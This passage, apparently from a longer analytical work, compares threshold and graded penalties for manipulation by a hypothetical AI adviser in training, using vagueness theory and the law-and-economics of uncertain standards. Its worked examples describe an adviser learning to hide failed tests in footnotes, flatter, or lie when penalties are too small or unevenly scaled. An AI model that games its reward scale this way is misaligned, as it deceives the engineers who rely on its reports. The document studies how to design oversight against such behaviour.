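In the series of a hundred small changes, message 60 was assigned a degree of manipulation of 0.6 only because round numbers made the arithmetic easy. A critic of graded penalties can complain that such degrees are as arbitrary as the threshold they replace. Philosophers of vagueness have developed this complaint into two objections, artificial precision and higher-order vagueness.

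### Exact numbers and sharp ends

*The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (Marra, 2013) traces the phrase "artificial precision" to Susan Haack, who objected in 1979 that fuzzy logic requires its users to say that a man of five feet ten inches is tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5. Michael Tye complained that degrees replace vagueness with "the most incredible and refined precision". Keefe asked what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Even Smith, who believes in degrees of truth, accepts that nothing seems to make "Bob is bald" true to degree 0.61 rather than 0.62.

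Better measurement would not remove doubt about the degrees. The height of Haack's man is already known, and message 60 may be an absolute borderline case, which would leave an auditor nothing further to check.

Higher-order vagueness concerns the ends of the scale. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins, so "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases too. If every message has an exact degree, the series contains a last message that is manipulative to degree 0 and a first one that is manipulative to degree 1, so the theory has replaced one sharp line with two. Adding values in between doesn't remove the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any finite number of them "just delays the inevitable". With infinitely many values there are infinitely many boundaries, and Williams mentions the one between sentences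 that are more than half true and the rest.

A theory can face either objection without the other. A reviewer who sorts messages into "innocent", "borderline" and "manipulative" uses no refined numbers but needs two sharp lines. An S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them has no sharp ends, but it gives message 60 a degree with endless decimal places. (It also makes the plain report very slightly manipulative, which seems wrong.)

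Fermüller explains that Smith divides higher-order vagueness into two problems. The location problem is that nothing seems to fix where a boundary lies, and the jolt problem is that things change abruptly when one crosses it. A graded penalty deals well with jolts. If the maximum is 20 points and the penalty rises evenly, the step from the last completely innocent message to the next one adds a fifth of a point. The sharp boundary where penalties begin does little harm unless something else depends on it. If a company lost its licence after any penalty above zero, for example, the scheme would be a threshold prohibition with its line at the bottom of the scale.

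### What it would mean to be manipulative to degree 0.5

The logician Petr Hájek answered the charge of artificial precision by saying that fuzzy logic studies sound inference, and that assigning degrees to particular sentences is outside its scope. Marra agrees that the logic doesn't require such an assignment. One can reason about message 60 while knowing nothing about its degree, or knowing only that it lies in some range. The difficulty begins when someone picks a number, and Marra divides it into a mathematical question and a question about meaning.

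Suppose "this message is manipulative" is true to some fixed degree. Certain compound sentences built from it will then be completely true, and together they form a maximally consistent theory, to which no further sentence can be added without contradiction. In Łukasiewicz's logic, different degrees always produce different theories, so we can distinguish 0.6 from 0.5 by which sentences are completely true, without mentioning either number.

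The other question is whether those sentences mean anything to someone who uses the word. At degree 1, the key sentence is that the message is clearly manipulative, and at degree 0, that it clearly isn't. At degree 0.5, the key sentence is that the message is neither more nor less a case of manipulation than of innocence. Marra gives key sentences only for these three degrees and says that further work is needed.

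A designer can explain degrees 0, 0.5 and 1 to reviewers in ordinary words, but will probably have to use examples for the rest of the scale. For example, under the Łukasiewicz rule for "or", which adds degrees, a message is manipulative to degree 1/3 exactly when "it is manipulative or it is manipulative" is as true as "it is not manipulative", because 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 − 1/3. English speakers don't repeat a sentence to double its truth, so this definition doesn't explain the degree in ordinary words.

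Dorothy Edgington and Roy Cook attach less importance to the exact numbers. Edgington wants an account precise enough to show the puzzling features of vague reasoning, but does not expect it to supply exact values. Cook distinguishes the parts of a model that represent something from those that are artefacts of modelling. If a road map shows a motorway as a red line a millimetre wide, the line's route is informative but its colour and width are not. Similarly, the difference between degrees of 0.1 and 0.6 may represent something real even though the difference between 0.59 and 0.60 does not.

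This seems a good answer for a theory of reasoning, but it works less well for a penalty, which converts every difference into points. With a maximum of 20, a hundredth of a degree changes the penalty by 0.2 points, whether or not it represents anything. The designer could round every degree to the nearest tenth, but that would bring back jumps, with messages at 0.54 and 0.56 receiving 10 and 12 points.

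### Adding degrees of degrees

Another response is to build doubt about the degrees into the theory. Before his book, Smith proposed blurry sets, in which a claim about a degree is itself true to a degree. "Message 60 is manipulative to degree 0.6" might be true to degree 0.8, the statement that it is true to degree 0.8 might be true to degree 0.7, and so on without end. Formally, each object has a function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every finite sequence of such numbers.

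Blurry sets allow doubt at every level, and Smith can describe them in precise mathematical language. But they replace an exact number with an exact function. Someone must still explain why message 60 has this function and not a slightly different one, and Keefe's question applies to every value in it.

Engineers use simpler devices of the same kind. An interval-valued fuzzy set gives message 60 a range of degrees, such as 0.5 to 0.7. A type-2 fuzzy set, an idea of Zadeh's from the 1970s, grades the degrees in the range. It might count 0.6 as completely suitable for the message, 0.55 and 0.65 as half suitable, and anything outside the range as unsuitable. Neither gets rid of artificial precision, because an interval has exact ends and a type-2 set has exact grades, but unlike a single number, both record how much doubt there is. To impose a penalty, however, the designer must reduce the range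 or the grades to one number, for example by taking the centre.

Tye's own proposal avoids numbers. He recognises three truth values (true, false and indefinite) and leaves the values themselves vague, so there is no fact about which message is the last for which "innocent" is true rather than indefinite. He can refuse to draw that line because his theory is also stated in vague language. But someone who has to impose 0, 10 or 20 points must put each message into one of three classes, with a 10-point jump from each class to the next.

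### Many acceptable scales, or one hidden one

On Smith's later theory, fuzzy plurivaluationism, degrees are exact, but no single assignment of them is the right one. Competent use of "manipulative" is compatible with many assignments, so a message might be manipulative to degree 0.3 on one acceptable assignment and 0.5 on another. The theory solves the jolt problem because the degrees rise smoothly on every assignment. It solves the location problem because the assignments place the boundary differently and none of these placements is the correct one.

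The theory also removes an odd consequence of using a single scale. Fermüller asks whether someone who hears that Peter is rather nice and rather small must decide which description is truer of him. On Smith's theory they need not, because acceptable assignments can order the two descriptions differently. A rule against manipulation faces the same difficulty with a guilt trip and a misleading footnote. On a single scale, one must be more manipulative than the other or both must be exactly equal, even if nothing about the acts supports any of these rankings.

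One can then ask which assignments are acceptable and why, for example, the lowest acceptable degree for a message should be 0.3 rather than 0.29. Smith answers that "acceptable" is not itself vague in his sense, although different acceptable interpretations may draw its boundary in different places. Williams doubts that Smith can confine all the unsettledness to one technical word, because linguists state what words mean in detailed theories that use ordinary vague vocabulary.

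John MacFarlane is willing to say that one assignment of degrees is right and that people cannot know which. In *Papers*, the annotated list of his publications, he calls this view fuzzy epistemicism. It combines many truth values with the epistemicist's idea that vagueness is a form of ignorance, and he argues that the combination has advantages over both the many-valued approach and epistemicism alone. Whatever fixes the epistemicist's unknowable line between innocent and manipulative messages could presumably fix an unknowable curve instead, giving each message a degree of manipulativeness.

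Anyone who can't believe in a hidden line probably won't believe in a hidden curve either. But a compromise penalty is closer to correct if what's hidden is a curve. With a maximum of 100 points, a penalty of 40 is far too high or far too low if there is a hidden line, but it is wrong by at most 10 points if there is a hidden degree between 0.3 and 0.5.

### The case that higher-order vagueness is an illusion

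Some philosophers think that there is no hierarchy of borderline cases. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, examines why people believe in one. One reason is Michael Dummett's observation that the word "hill" would not become precise if we called everything between a hill and a mountain an "eminence", because the line between hills and eminences would be vague too. Another is that some series change without any abrupt step. If "pearl" covers natural pearls, excludes plastic ones and leaves artificial pearls undecided, a row that runs from natural to artificial to plastic has two abrupt changes. A row of colour patches from red to orange has none. People may try to explain this difference by placing borderline cases between the reds and the borderline cases, then more at each new edge, without end.

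Wright calls this the buffering view and argues that it leads back to the sorites paradox. On this view, a message that is definitely definitely innocent never comes immediately before one that is definitely not definitely innocent, because some borderline case must separate them. Wright's argument assumes that this principle is itself definite and adds the plausible rule that whatever follows from definite truths is also definite.

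1. Message 100, the lie, is definitely not definitely innocent.
2. Suppose message 99 is definitely innocent. By the rule, it is definitely definitely innocent. But it comes immediately before message 100, which the principle forbids. So message 99 is not definitely innocent.
3. That conclusion follows from definite truths, so message 99 is definitely not definitely innocent.
4. The same reasoning applies to message 98, and eventually to message 0. So the plain report is not definitely innocent.

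Defenders of the hierarchy can reject the rule. Rejecting it makes "definitely definitely innocent" a stronger claim than "definitely innocent". Wright replies that they must then explain how "definitely" works, and that they face a new paradox about cases that remain definite however often one repeats the word. He also mentions a difficulty with counting. Infinitely many kinds of borderline case cannot each have their own message in a series of 101, so some message would have to belong to infinitely many kinds.

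Diana Raffman considers it significant that speakers do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of such cases reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people also avoid repeating "know" or "million" within a phrase, and that such phrases are confusing but meaningful. Some empirical evidence supports Raffman's related claim that speakers never have to call anything borderline, since a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

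In the doctoral thesis *Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bolton (2018) abandons the usual definition of a vague word as one with borderline cases and no knowable boundary. Bolton instead proposes, roughly, that as things gradually change, competent speakers need not agree on when to apply a vague word, deny that it applies or respond in some other way. Bolton concludes that no theory of what vague words mean can be strictly correct, although some can still be good.

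Wright's argument is most damaging to a hierarchy of separate kinds of borderline case. Smith does not need such a hierarchy, because he thinks the demand for ever higher orders of borderline case is really a demand for a gradual transition, which degrees provide directly. Fermüller suspects that this dismisses the hierarchy too quickly for those who explain vagueness by shifts of conversational context, since they still want to distinguish clear borderline cases from doubtful ones. Haack's objection still applies even if higher-order vagueness is an illusion, because nobody has said why message 60 should be manipulative to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5.

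### What the doubt costs a penalty

Suppose the acceptable degrees for some message run from 0.3 to 0.5. If the penalty rises linearly with the degree to a maximum of 20 points, the message can receive anything from 6 to 10 points. Under a prohibition with a threshold of 0.4, it receives either 0 or 20.

The general rule is that the effect of the doubt cannot exceed the slope of the penalty multiplied by the width of the disagreement. If the penalty *f* never rises by more than *L* points per unit of degree, then for any two acceptable degrees *a* and *b*,

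|*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)| ≤ *L* × |*a* − *b*|.

Here the slope is 20 and the width is 0.2, so the penalties from two acceptable assignments can differ by at most 4 points. If the designer uses the middle degree, the penalty is within 2 points of every acceptable alternative. A threshold prohibition has no such *L*, so even the smallest disagreement about the degree can determine whether the full penalty applies, if the threshold falls within the range of disagreement.

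The same rule limits the effect of doubt about the range itself. If nobody can say whether the lowest acceptable degree is 0.3 or 0.29, the doubt about the lowest acceptable penalty is only between 6 points and 5.8. Further levels of doubt matter little if each is much smaller than the one before, though the theory does not guarantee this.

A continuous penalty can still be too steep for the rule to help. If the penalty stays at 0 up to degree 0.35 and reaches 20 at degree 0.45, its slope in between is 200, and the message can again receive anything from 0 to 20. The slope can also vary along the scale. A penalty of 20*x*² ranges from 1.8 to 5 points for degrees between 0.3 and 0.5, but from 12.8 to 20 for degrees between 0.8 and 1. The steeper slope at high degrees may be sensible if people disagree less about flagrant manipulation.

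With a probabilistic penalty, the doubt affects the odds instead, and the adviser faces a 30 to 50 percent chance of losing 20 points.

On average, a graded penalty can leave as much in dispute as a threshold prohibition. Suppose that acts fall evenly along the scale and that the range of acceptable degrees for each act is 0.02 wide. Under the straight-line penalty, 0.4 points are in dispute for every act. Under the threshold prohibition, 20 points are in dispute for about one act in fifty and none for the others, which also averages about 0.4. Spreading the dispute over all the acts is an advantage if large errors are disproportionately bad, or if conduct gathers near the line, as it tends to under optimization.

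### Why the errors do not average out

The bound applies to one act at a time. We can't assume the errors will cancel over many acts, even if a designer's scale is a little high for some and a little low for others, because an optimizer selects the acts rather than sampling them at random.

Suppose the adviser has four tactics that are equally good at winning approval, and any degree from 0.3 to 0.5 is acceptable for each. The designer has adopted one acceptable scale, and the maximum penalty is again 20 points.

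| Tactic | Degree on the designer's scale | Penalty | Difference from the middle penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the failures to a footnote | 0.5 | 10 | +2 |
| Asking for an answer "tonight" | 0.45 | 9 | +1 |
| Flattering the engineer | 0.35 | 7 | −1 |
| Appealing to her loyalty | 0.3 | 6 | −2 |

The average penalty is 8 points, so an audit that weighted each tactic equally would show no bias. But training that rewards approval and subtracts the penalty will favour the appeal to loyalty, which has a penalty of only 6 points. After a thousand such messages, the total penalty is 2,000 points lower than it would have been at the middle degree.

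If no acceptable scale is more correct than the others, 6 points is not a wrong penalty for any one of these messages. But the adviser has still learned to prefer appeals to loyalty over footnotes because of a difference that, by assumption, reflects nothing in the acts. The designer also gets a more lenient rule than the average suggested.

The slope bound still holds for each message: the adviser's penalty is at most 4 points below what the strictest acceptable scale would impose. But the calculation must use the widest disagreement over any act available to the adviser, and an optimizer may well find unusual acts that produce much wider disagreement than familiar ones. If the acceptable degrees for some new tactic range from 0.1 to 0.8, the penalty could be 14 points below the strictest acceptable one.

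A designer could remove this shortfall by using the highest acceptable degree for each act, but this would penalise messages that may be innocent more harshly. If the acceptable degrees for a brief but honest summary run from 0 to 0.1, the adviser would lose 2 points for writing one. Alternatively, the designer could pick one of the acceptable scales at random for each message. The adviser could no longer exploit the quirks of a single scale, but it would still favour tactics with a low average degree across the scales.

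### Averaging and stipulation

Since the acceptable scales disagree, averaging them looks like a neutral solution. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2025) sets out the mathematics for a closely related case. It starts from the measure over precisifications that Lewis and Kamp suggested, and gives more weight to more admissible precisifications. Each precisification makes a sentence either true or false, but one can take a weighted average of fuzzy assignments in the same way.

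Suppose three acceptable assignments give a message the degrees 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights, the average is 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.37. Keefe could ask why the message is manipulative to degree 0.4 rather than 0.37. Averaging over possible weightings would itself require weights. The average is therefore another precise assignment, and there is no more reason to think it true than any of the original three. It may still be a good choice, because it reduces the effect of peculiarities that only one scale has, such as the low degree for appeals to loyalty.

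A designer can stipulate a scale, just as a rule-maker can stipulate a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. But a speaker who admits to departing from ordinary usage no longer has to defend the cut-off as part of what the word means. Like a stipulated line, the scale should respect the clear cases and be simple enough for reviewers to apply. It should put the plain report at 0 and the lie at 1, and keep any ranking of messages that everyone agrees on. It should also be fruitful, which depends on whether advisers graded on it report failed tests more plainly.

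Several of the theories make choosing a scale look natural. In later work, MacFarlane treats vagueness as indecision about where to draw lines, so a designer who adopts a scale is deciding something that was open. If Bolton is right that vague words have no correct semantics, there is no true scale that the designer's could fail to match. A fuzzy epistemicist must admit that the chosen scale is almost certainly wrong, but can accept it as a working estimate.

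If a legislature may stipulate a scale of penalties, it may also stipulate a threshold, which is easier to publish and remember and leaves only one number to argue about. Artificial precision is therefore a poor reason to prefer either design. An advantage of the graded penalty is that choosing a different scale would have changed the outcome less. For the message with degrees from 0.3 to 0.5, another reasonable scale would have changed the penalty by at most 4 points, while another reasonable threshold could have changed it by 20.

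When explaining a penalty of 8 points to the adviser's developer, the designer can say only that messages of that kind score 0.4 on the published scale, and that they would not score 0 or 1 on any acceptable scale. It would be false to say that the message really was manipulative to degree 0.4.

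## What conduct pays under a line, a slope and an uncertain penalty

Once a designer has defined a scale of manipulation, training will push the adviser towards the degree that yields the most reward after penalties, which depends on both the size and the shape of the penalty. Economists of law have studied the same problem since the 1980s, mostly in the context of railway accidents and factory pollution. An example with made-up numbers shows their main results.

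### One adviser and two kinds of fine

As before, *x* is the degree of manipulation, from 0 for the plain report to 1 for the lie. Suppose that manipulation to degree *x* earns the adviser

*B*(*x*) = 10*x* − 5*x*²

points more than the plain report would. The first bit of slant is worth the most. The gain rises at a rate of 10 points per unit at *x* = 0, and the rate falls steadily to zero at *x* = 1, where the total gain is 5. Selective emphasis at 0.3 gains 2.55 points and false urgency at 0.6 gains 4.2.

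Under a threshold prohibition with its line at 0.5, the adviser's best choice is exactly 0.5, which gains 3.75 points without a fine. Telling the outright lie would gain 1.25 points more, so any fine above 1.25, whether 2 or 6, keeps the adviser at the line.

Now replace the line with the lottery in which one randomly drawn rater decides whether the adviser pays. Let *F*(*x*) be the objection share at degree *x*, and suppose it follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest in the middle:

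*F*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − 0.5)/0.1)).

Half the raters object at the centre, 0.5. The scale, 0.1, sets how steeply that share rises with *x*, so about 12 percent object at 0.3, 88 percent at 0.7 and 99 percent at 1. Some raters, 0.7 percent, object even to the plain report. (Estimating such a curve from real raters is a separate problem.) With a fine of *P*, the adviser's expected score is *B*(*x*) − *P* × *F*(*x*).

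With a fine of 6, the best choice falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, where 13 percent of raters object. The adviser stops there because a small further increase in *x* would add about as much to the expected fine as to the gain. With a fine of 2, the best choice jumps to about 0.98. Under the lottery, the expected fine at 0.5 is already 1 point, only about 1 point less than the near-certain fine for the lie, and the lie gains 1.25 points more. A smooth penalty that is too small is therefore worse than a threshold with the same fine.

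As the fine rises past about 2.46, the best choice drops abruptly from 0.98 to 0.44. The result of training also depends on the search method. At a fine of 2, the expected score has a local peak of 2.75 at 0.5, dips by about 0.01, and then climbs to 3.01 near the lie. A training process that accepted only tiny improvements would stop at 0.5, but one that explored slightly more would cross the dip.

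The profitable borderline region is the range of partly manipulative conduct that still earns more than the plain report after the expected penalty. With a fine of 6, it extends to about 0.58, past the old line, even though the most profitable choice is lower. An adviser that has found that choice manipulates less than it would under the line, but one that is still experimenting may be rewarded for conduct that the line would have made unprofitable.

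| Fine | Best choice of *x* | Raters who object to it | Conduct pays up to | Expected fine for the plain report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 99% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 13% | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 4% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 150 | about 0 | 0.7% | about 0 | 1.0 |

Larger fines shrink the region slowly, and the plain report becomes the best choice only when the fine reaches about 150. At that level, about one plain report in 150 loses 150 points, an expected loss of 1 point for blameless conduct. If the adviser could avoid this loss by saying nothing, silence would score better than an honest report. The developer could offset the loss by adding a flat bonus to every message, which wouldn't change how messages compare with each other, but the honest adviser would still face a small chance of a very large loss.

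### Why doubt about the line can push either way

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out the general case for the US Federal Trade Commission. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let *x* be the risk of fire. The railway gains *B*(*x*) from running more trains or spending less on spark arresters, and its neighbours expect to lose *L*(*x*). The best outcome for everyone together is *x*\*, where a little more risk would gain the railway exactly as much as it would cost the neighbours, so that *B*′(*x*\*) = *L*′(*x*\*). (The prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with *x*.)

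A court will hold the railway liable if *x* exceeds some standard, but the railway doesn't know in advance where the court will put it. *F*(*x*) is now the probability that the standard turns out to be below *x*. If a liable railway pays for the whole harm, its expected profit is

*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*),

which rises with *x* at the rate

*B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*).

At *x*\* one can replace *B*′ with *L*′, which gives

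[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

The railway profits by going beyond *x*\* if this is positive, which Calfee and Craswell call undercompliance, and by stopping short of *x*\* if it is negative, which is overcompliance. The first term is the extra harm multiplied by the chance that the railway escapes paying for it. The second arises because a slightly riskier railway is also slightly more likely to have to pay for all the harm, including the part it would have caused anyway. Earlier models of deterrence usually left out this second term because they treated the chance of punishment as depending on how hard the police worked, not on how bad the conduct was.

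Suppose the adviser's messages cause harm of 5*x*² points. The gain and the harm then rise at the same rate, 5 points per unit, at *x*\* = 0.5. Half the raters object at that point, *F*′ is 2.5 and the harm is 1.25, so the expression is 0.5 × 5 − 2.5 × 1.25 = −0.625. The adviser therefore overcomplies slightly and settles at about 0.48.

Errors that are equally likely in either direction still distort conduct, though some earlier writers had supposed that they cancel out. Calfee and Craswell show this for standards spread symmetrically around *x*\*. Overcompliance is the usual result, but undercompliance becomes likely when *x*\* is close to zero, because the harm there is small and the threat of having to pay for it deters little. Undercompliance is the greater worry for manipulation, since the best level may well be close to zero. If the harm were 45*x*², *x*\* would be 0.1, and the adviser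 would choose about 0.13 even with the raters' curve centred on 0.1.

The same formula applies to a graded penalty that does not depend on chance. Some courts, for example, divide the cost of an accident according to fault, so a defendant's share rises from nothing to the full cost as the conduct gets worse. *F*(*x*) then stands for the share charged instead of the probability of being charged, so this kind of penalty can also err in either direction.

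### Charging only for the excess

A designer could avoid a sudden jump in the penalty by starting it at zero at the line and charging only for the additional harm from exceeding it. If the court sets the standard at *z*, a railway at *x* then pays *L*(*x*) − *L*(*z*). This works when the line is known, but when the line is uncertain it always leads to undercompliance unless liability at *x*\* is certain.

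The reason is that a railway just over the line owes almost nothing, so becoming slightly safer saves it nothing by making liability less likely. The second term therefore disappears, and the rate at *x*\* is [1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*), which reflects only the chance of getting away with the extra harm and cannot be negative. In the adviser's case, charging only for harm above an uncertain standard moves the best choice from 0.48 to about 0.59.

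Several corrections can bring conduct back to *x*\*. One is to add a starting payment for anyone who crosses the line, which restores part of the jump. Another is to multiply the charge.

| Correction | Formula, evaluated at *x*\* | Value for the adviser | Resulting *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payment added to the excess harm | (1 − *F*)*L*′ / *F*′ | 1 point | 0.5 |
| Multiplier on the excess harm | 1 / *F* | 2 | 0.5 |
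| Multiplier on the full harm | *L*′ / (*FL*′ + *F*′*L*) | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Fixed fine | *L*′ / *F*′ | 2 points | 0.98 |

The advice in the second row, to divide the harm by the probability of punishment, goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. It is right only for the excess harm. Applying it to the full harm would double a charge that was already slightly too high.

At the fine the formula gives in the last row, 0.5 is only the local peak described above. The adviser cannot improve on it by a small change, but does better near the lie. No fixed fine makes 0.5 the best choice overall, because a fine large enough to rule out the lie pushes the lower peak down to 0.44 or less. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, compares penalties multiplied case by case, penalties multiplied by an average, and constant fines. A constant fine should sometimes be higher and sometimes lower than the average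 harm divided by the average probability of punishment. He also notes that the three methods require different amounts of information from the legal system.

Calfee and Craswell describe two further solutions. A court could divide each railway's harm by that railway's own probability of liability, so that the expected payment always equals the harm. But the worst offenders would then get the smallest multiplier, because they are the most likely to be caught, and this looks unjust. Alternatively, the court could pay railways that stay below the standard at the same rate as it charges those above it. Uncertainty about the line would then have no effect on incentives, because the rate is the same on both sides. Calfee and Craswell object that every railway would have to come to court to collect or to pay. That objection largely disappears in training, because the developer scores every message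 anyway, though someone must still put a number on the harm.

Another option is to move the line. If raters became stricter and the centre of their curve moved from 0.5 to 0.4, the best choice for an adviser facing a fine of 6 would fall from 0.31 to about 0.23. But Calfee and Craswell warn that tightening a standard can backfire when the penalty covers more than the excess harm. With a fine of 3, the same shift raises the adviser's best choice from 0.40 to 0.99, because stricter raters make moderate slant nearly as risky as lying, and lying gains more.

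### The first small step and the slope at zero

If the aim is to prevent all manipulation, the penalty's slope at the start of the scale matters most. This assumes for now that the developer can measure *x* exactly and needs no lottery.

A quadratic penalty of *kx*² is gentle with small lapses and harsh with large ones. The adviser's score is 10*x* − 5*x*² − *kx*², which is highest at

*x* = 5 / (5 + *k*).

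Raising *k* lowers the most profitable amount of manipulation but never brings it to zero. The penalty's slope starts at zero, so a very small amount of manipulation draws almost no penalty, while the gain starts at 10 points per unit. The most profitable amount is 0.5 when *k* is 5, 0.1 when *k* is 45 and 0.01 when *k* is 495. In each case, any amount up to twice that is still profitable.

Under a linear penalty of *kx*, the best choice of slant is 1 − *k*/10, which falls to zero at *k* = 10 and stays there for any larger *k*. At *k* = 10, the penalty on the first small amount of slant equals the gain from it. Each further amount adds the same penalty but a smaller gain, so it is a loss. No amount of slant is then profitable, even though the penalty never jumps and is zero for a plain report.

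Mathematicians often replace a constraint, such as "*x* must not exceed 0", with a penalty for breaking it, because problems without constraints are easier to solve. In optimization theory, such a penalty is exact if some finite weight makes the solution satisfy the constraint, and inexact if the solution only gets closer to satisfying it as the weight grows without limit. The linear penalty is exact here and the quadratic one is inexact. The linear penalty becomes exact when its weight reaches the constraint's shadow price, *B*′(0) = 10, which is the rate at which the adviser would gain if the constraint were relaxed slightly.

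A graded penalty holds conduct at an exact point if it has a kink, where it changes from flat for allowed conduct to rising at a definite rate beyond that. The kink need not be at zero. A developer who wants to leave honest brevity alone could set no penalty up to 0.2 and 8 points per unit above it, and the adviser would settle at 0.2. This graded penalty with a safe zone holds conduct at a line as firmly as a sudden jump in the penalty would. But the location of the kink must be known, because doubt about it turns the penalty into the excess-harm rule of the previous section, and conduct gradually rises again.

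In practice, methods that follow the slope can also overshoot a kink and oscillate around it, which is why the smooth quadratic penalty remains popular even though it leaves some violation.

Whether a probabilistic penalty acts more like a linear or a quadratic one depends on how the share of raters who object rises with *x*. If that share equaled *x*, a fine of 10 would work as a linear penalty and eliminate manipulation. With the logistic curve, it takes a fine of 150, because the curve is nearly flat at low *x*. If raters overlook slight slant, the developer faces something close to a quadratic penalty, however severely they judge the rest.

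The linear penalty's success also depends on accurate scores near zero, because a slope steep enough to deter the smallest manipulation also penalizes small scoring errors heavily. If a reviewer gives a plain report a score of 0.05 instead of 0, the adviser loses half a point. Under a quadratic penalty with *k* = 45, the adviser loses about a tenth of a point for the same mistake.

### Buying permission and breaking a rule

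In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden, and a price as a payment for doing what is permitted. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of his argument in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation*, explains that a sanction divides conduct into permitted and forbidden zones, and that the penalty usually jumps at the border. A price has no such jump, because a little more of the priced thing costs only a little more money.

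A typical sanction is far more than enough to deter most people, so moderate changes in its size or frequency have little effect, but moving the line has a large one. Under a price, people weigh a little more gain against a little more cost, so the size of the price always matters. For the adviser, tripling the fine from 2 to 6 made no difference under the line, while moving the line from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the adviser with it. Under the uncertain penalty, the same tripling moved the adviser from 0.98 to 0.31.

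Cooter concludes from this that officials should use sanctions when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm in each case, because sanctions require them only to put the line in the right place. They should use prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the right level of the activity. Manipulation fits neither case well, since the word is too vague to make the line easy to place and the harm done by a slanted summary is hard to measure. A designer who chooses a graded penalty to avoid placing a line may misjudge the harm instead, and a price set too low permits everything. A penalty that jumps at a line tolerates large errors in the size of the fine, which is an advantage when nobody knows how much the adviser stands to gain.

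A price also assumes that some amount of the activity is worth having. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System*, observes that pollution is desirable when its harm is small compared with the benefits of the activity that causes it, and that speeding can be desirable too. It is less clear that there is an optimal amount of deception. By hiding three failed tests, the adviser mostly gains an approval that the engineer would otherwise have withheld, so its gain should hardly count as a benefit. Leading with good news is different because a well-chosen emphasis may help a busy reader. A price seems defensible for borderline conduct that can be useful in this way, and a sanction for clear deceit. The two can be combined in a penalty that rises gradually across the borderline cases and jumps where the raters are no longer in doubt.

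Cooter himself thought that the economic view of law overlooks its moral side, because some misbehaviour should not be for sale. He also noted that sanctions usually depend on the offender's state of mind, while prices depend only on the harm. The calculations here ignore any effect this distinction has on behaviour. However, people may treat a fine as permission, as parents did in the day-care study that *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites against the simple theory of deterrence.

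### When an uncertain line does better than a clear one

Lawyers generally regard uncertainty as a defect. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), a legal article on deceptive online design, argues that clear rules alone cannot govern online deception. It also cites Craswell and Calfee on the risk that uncertain standards with large penalties will make firms too cautious. Some economists have nevertheless found conditions in which moderate uncertainty is useful.

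*Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) starts from the fact that care costs some potential injurers more than others. Ideally they would take different amounts of it, but the law demands the same "reasonable care" from all of them. If everyone knows exactly what that means, nearly everyone takes exactly that much care. In the paper's main example, all injurers whose costs of care are up to four times the average choose the standard itself. Random uncertainty about the standard breaks up this bunching, and people with lower costs of care then take more of it than people with higher costs, as an ideal law would require.

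As uncertainty increases, the total cost of accidents and precautions first rises, because people take excessive care to avoid liability. It then falls, in one example almost to the ideal level. When uncertainty is very high, the cost rises again because the penalty hardly depends on what anyone does.

The adviser's conduct shows a similar pattern. Keep the fine at 6 and the centre of the curve at 0.5, and let the raters disagree more and more:

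| Scale of the raters' curve | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice of *x* | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A little disagreement makes the adviser stay further from the line, but too much makes the objection share so insensitive to the message that more slant adds little to the expected penalty. Raskolnikov (2017) argues in *Probabilistic Compliance* that lower uncertainty tends to produce more compliant conduct, which fits the right-hand side of the table but not the left. He adds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by stressing that it is still ambiguous.

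Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, gives a different argument for leaving firms unsure which side of the line they are on. In his model, a firm chooses whether to take an action, and an authority sees a noisy measure of how serious the action is but not how much the firm gains by it. His example is a European competition rule that exempts certain contracts if the firms' market shares are below 30 percent. With perfect measurement, a firm at 25 percent signs such a contract even if it gains almost nothing, and a firm at 35 percent stays away even if it would gain a lot. If neither firm is sure what share the authority will find, the first risks a fine and gives up its nearly worthless contract, while the second has a chance of escaping a fine and may go ahead.

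Lang proves that both changes raise welfare on balance if the authority has chosen the threshold well and the uncertainty isn't too large. In his numerical example, the best amount of uncertainty raises welfare by 30 to 305 percent, depending on the assumptions. He doesn't recommend writing ambiguous laws on purpose, and he notes that uncertainty may also make corrupt officials harder to hold to account.

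Both models count the private gain or the saving in care as something of value. An adviser that gained twice as much as another from every degree of manipulation would choose 0.40 instead of 0.31 under the lottery with a fine of 6, whereas a cliff would hold both at 0.5. This flexibility is useful if the first adviser gains more because it has an urgent warning to deliver and needs a stronger tone, but it is a fault if that adviser simply deals with a more trusting engineer. The penalty works the same way in both cases, because its effect depends on the size of the gain and not on the reason for it.

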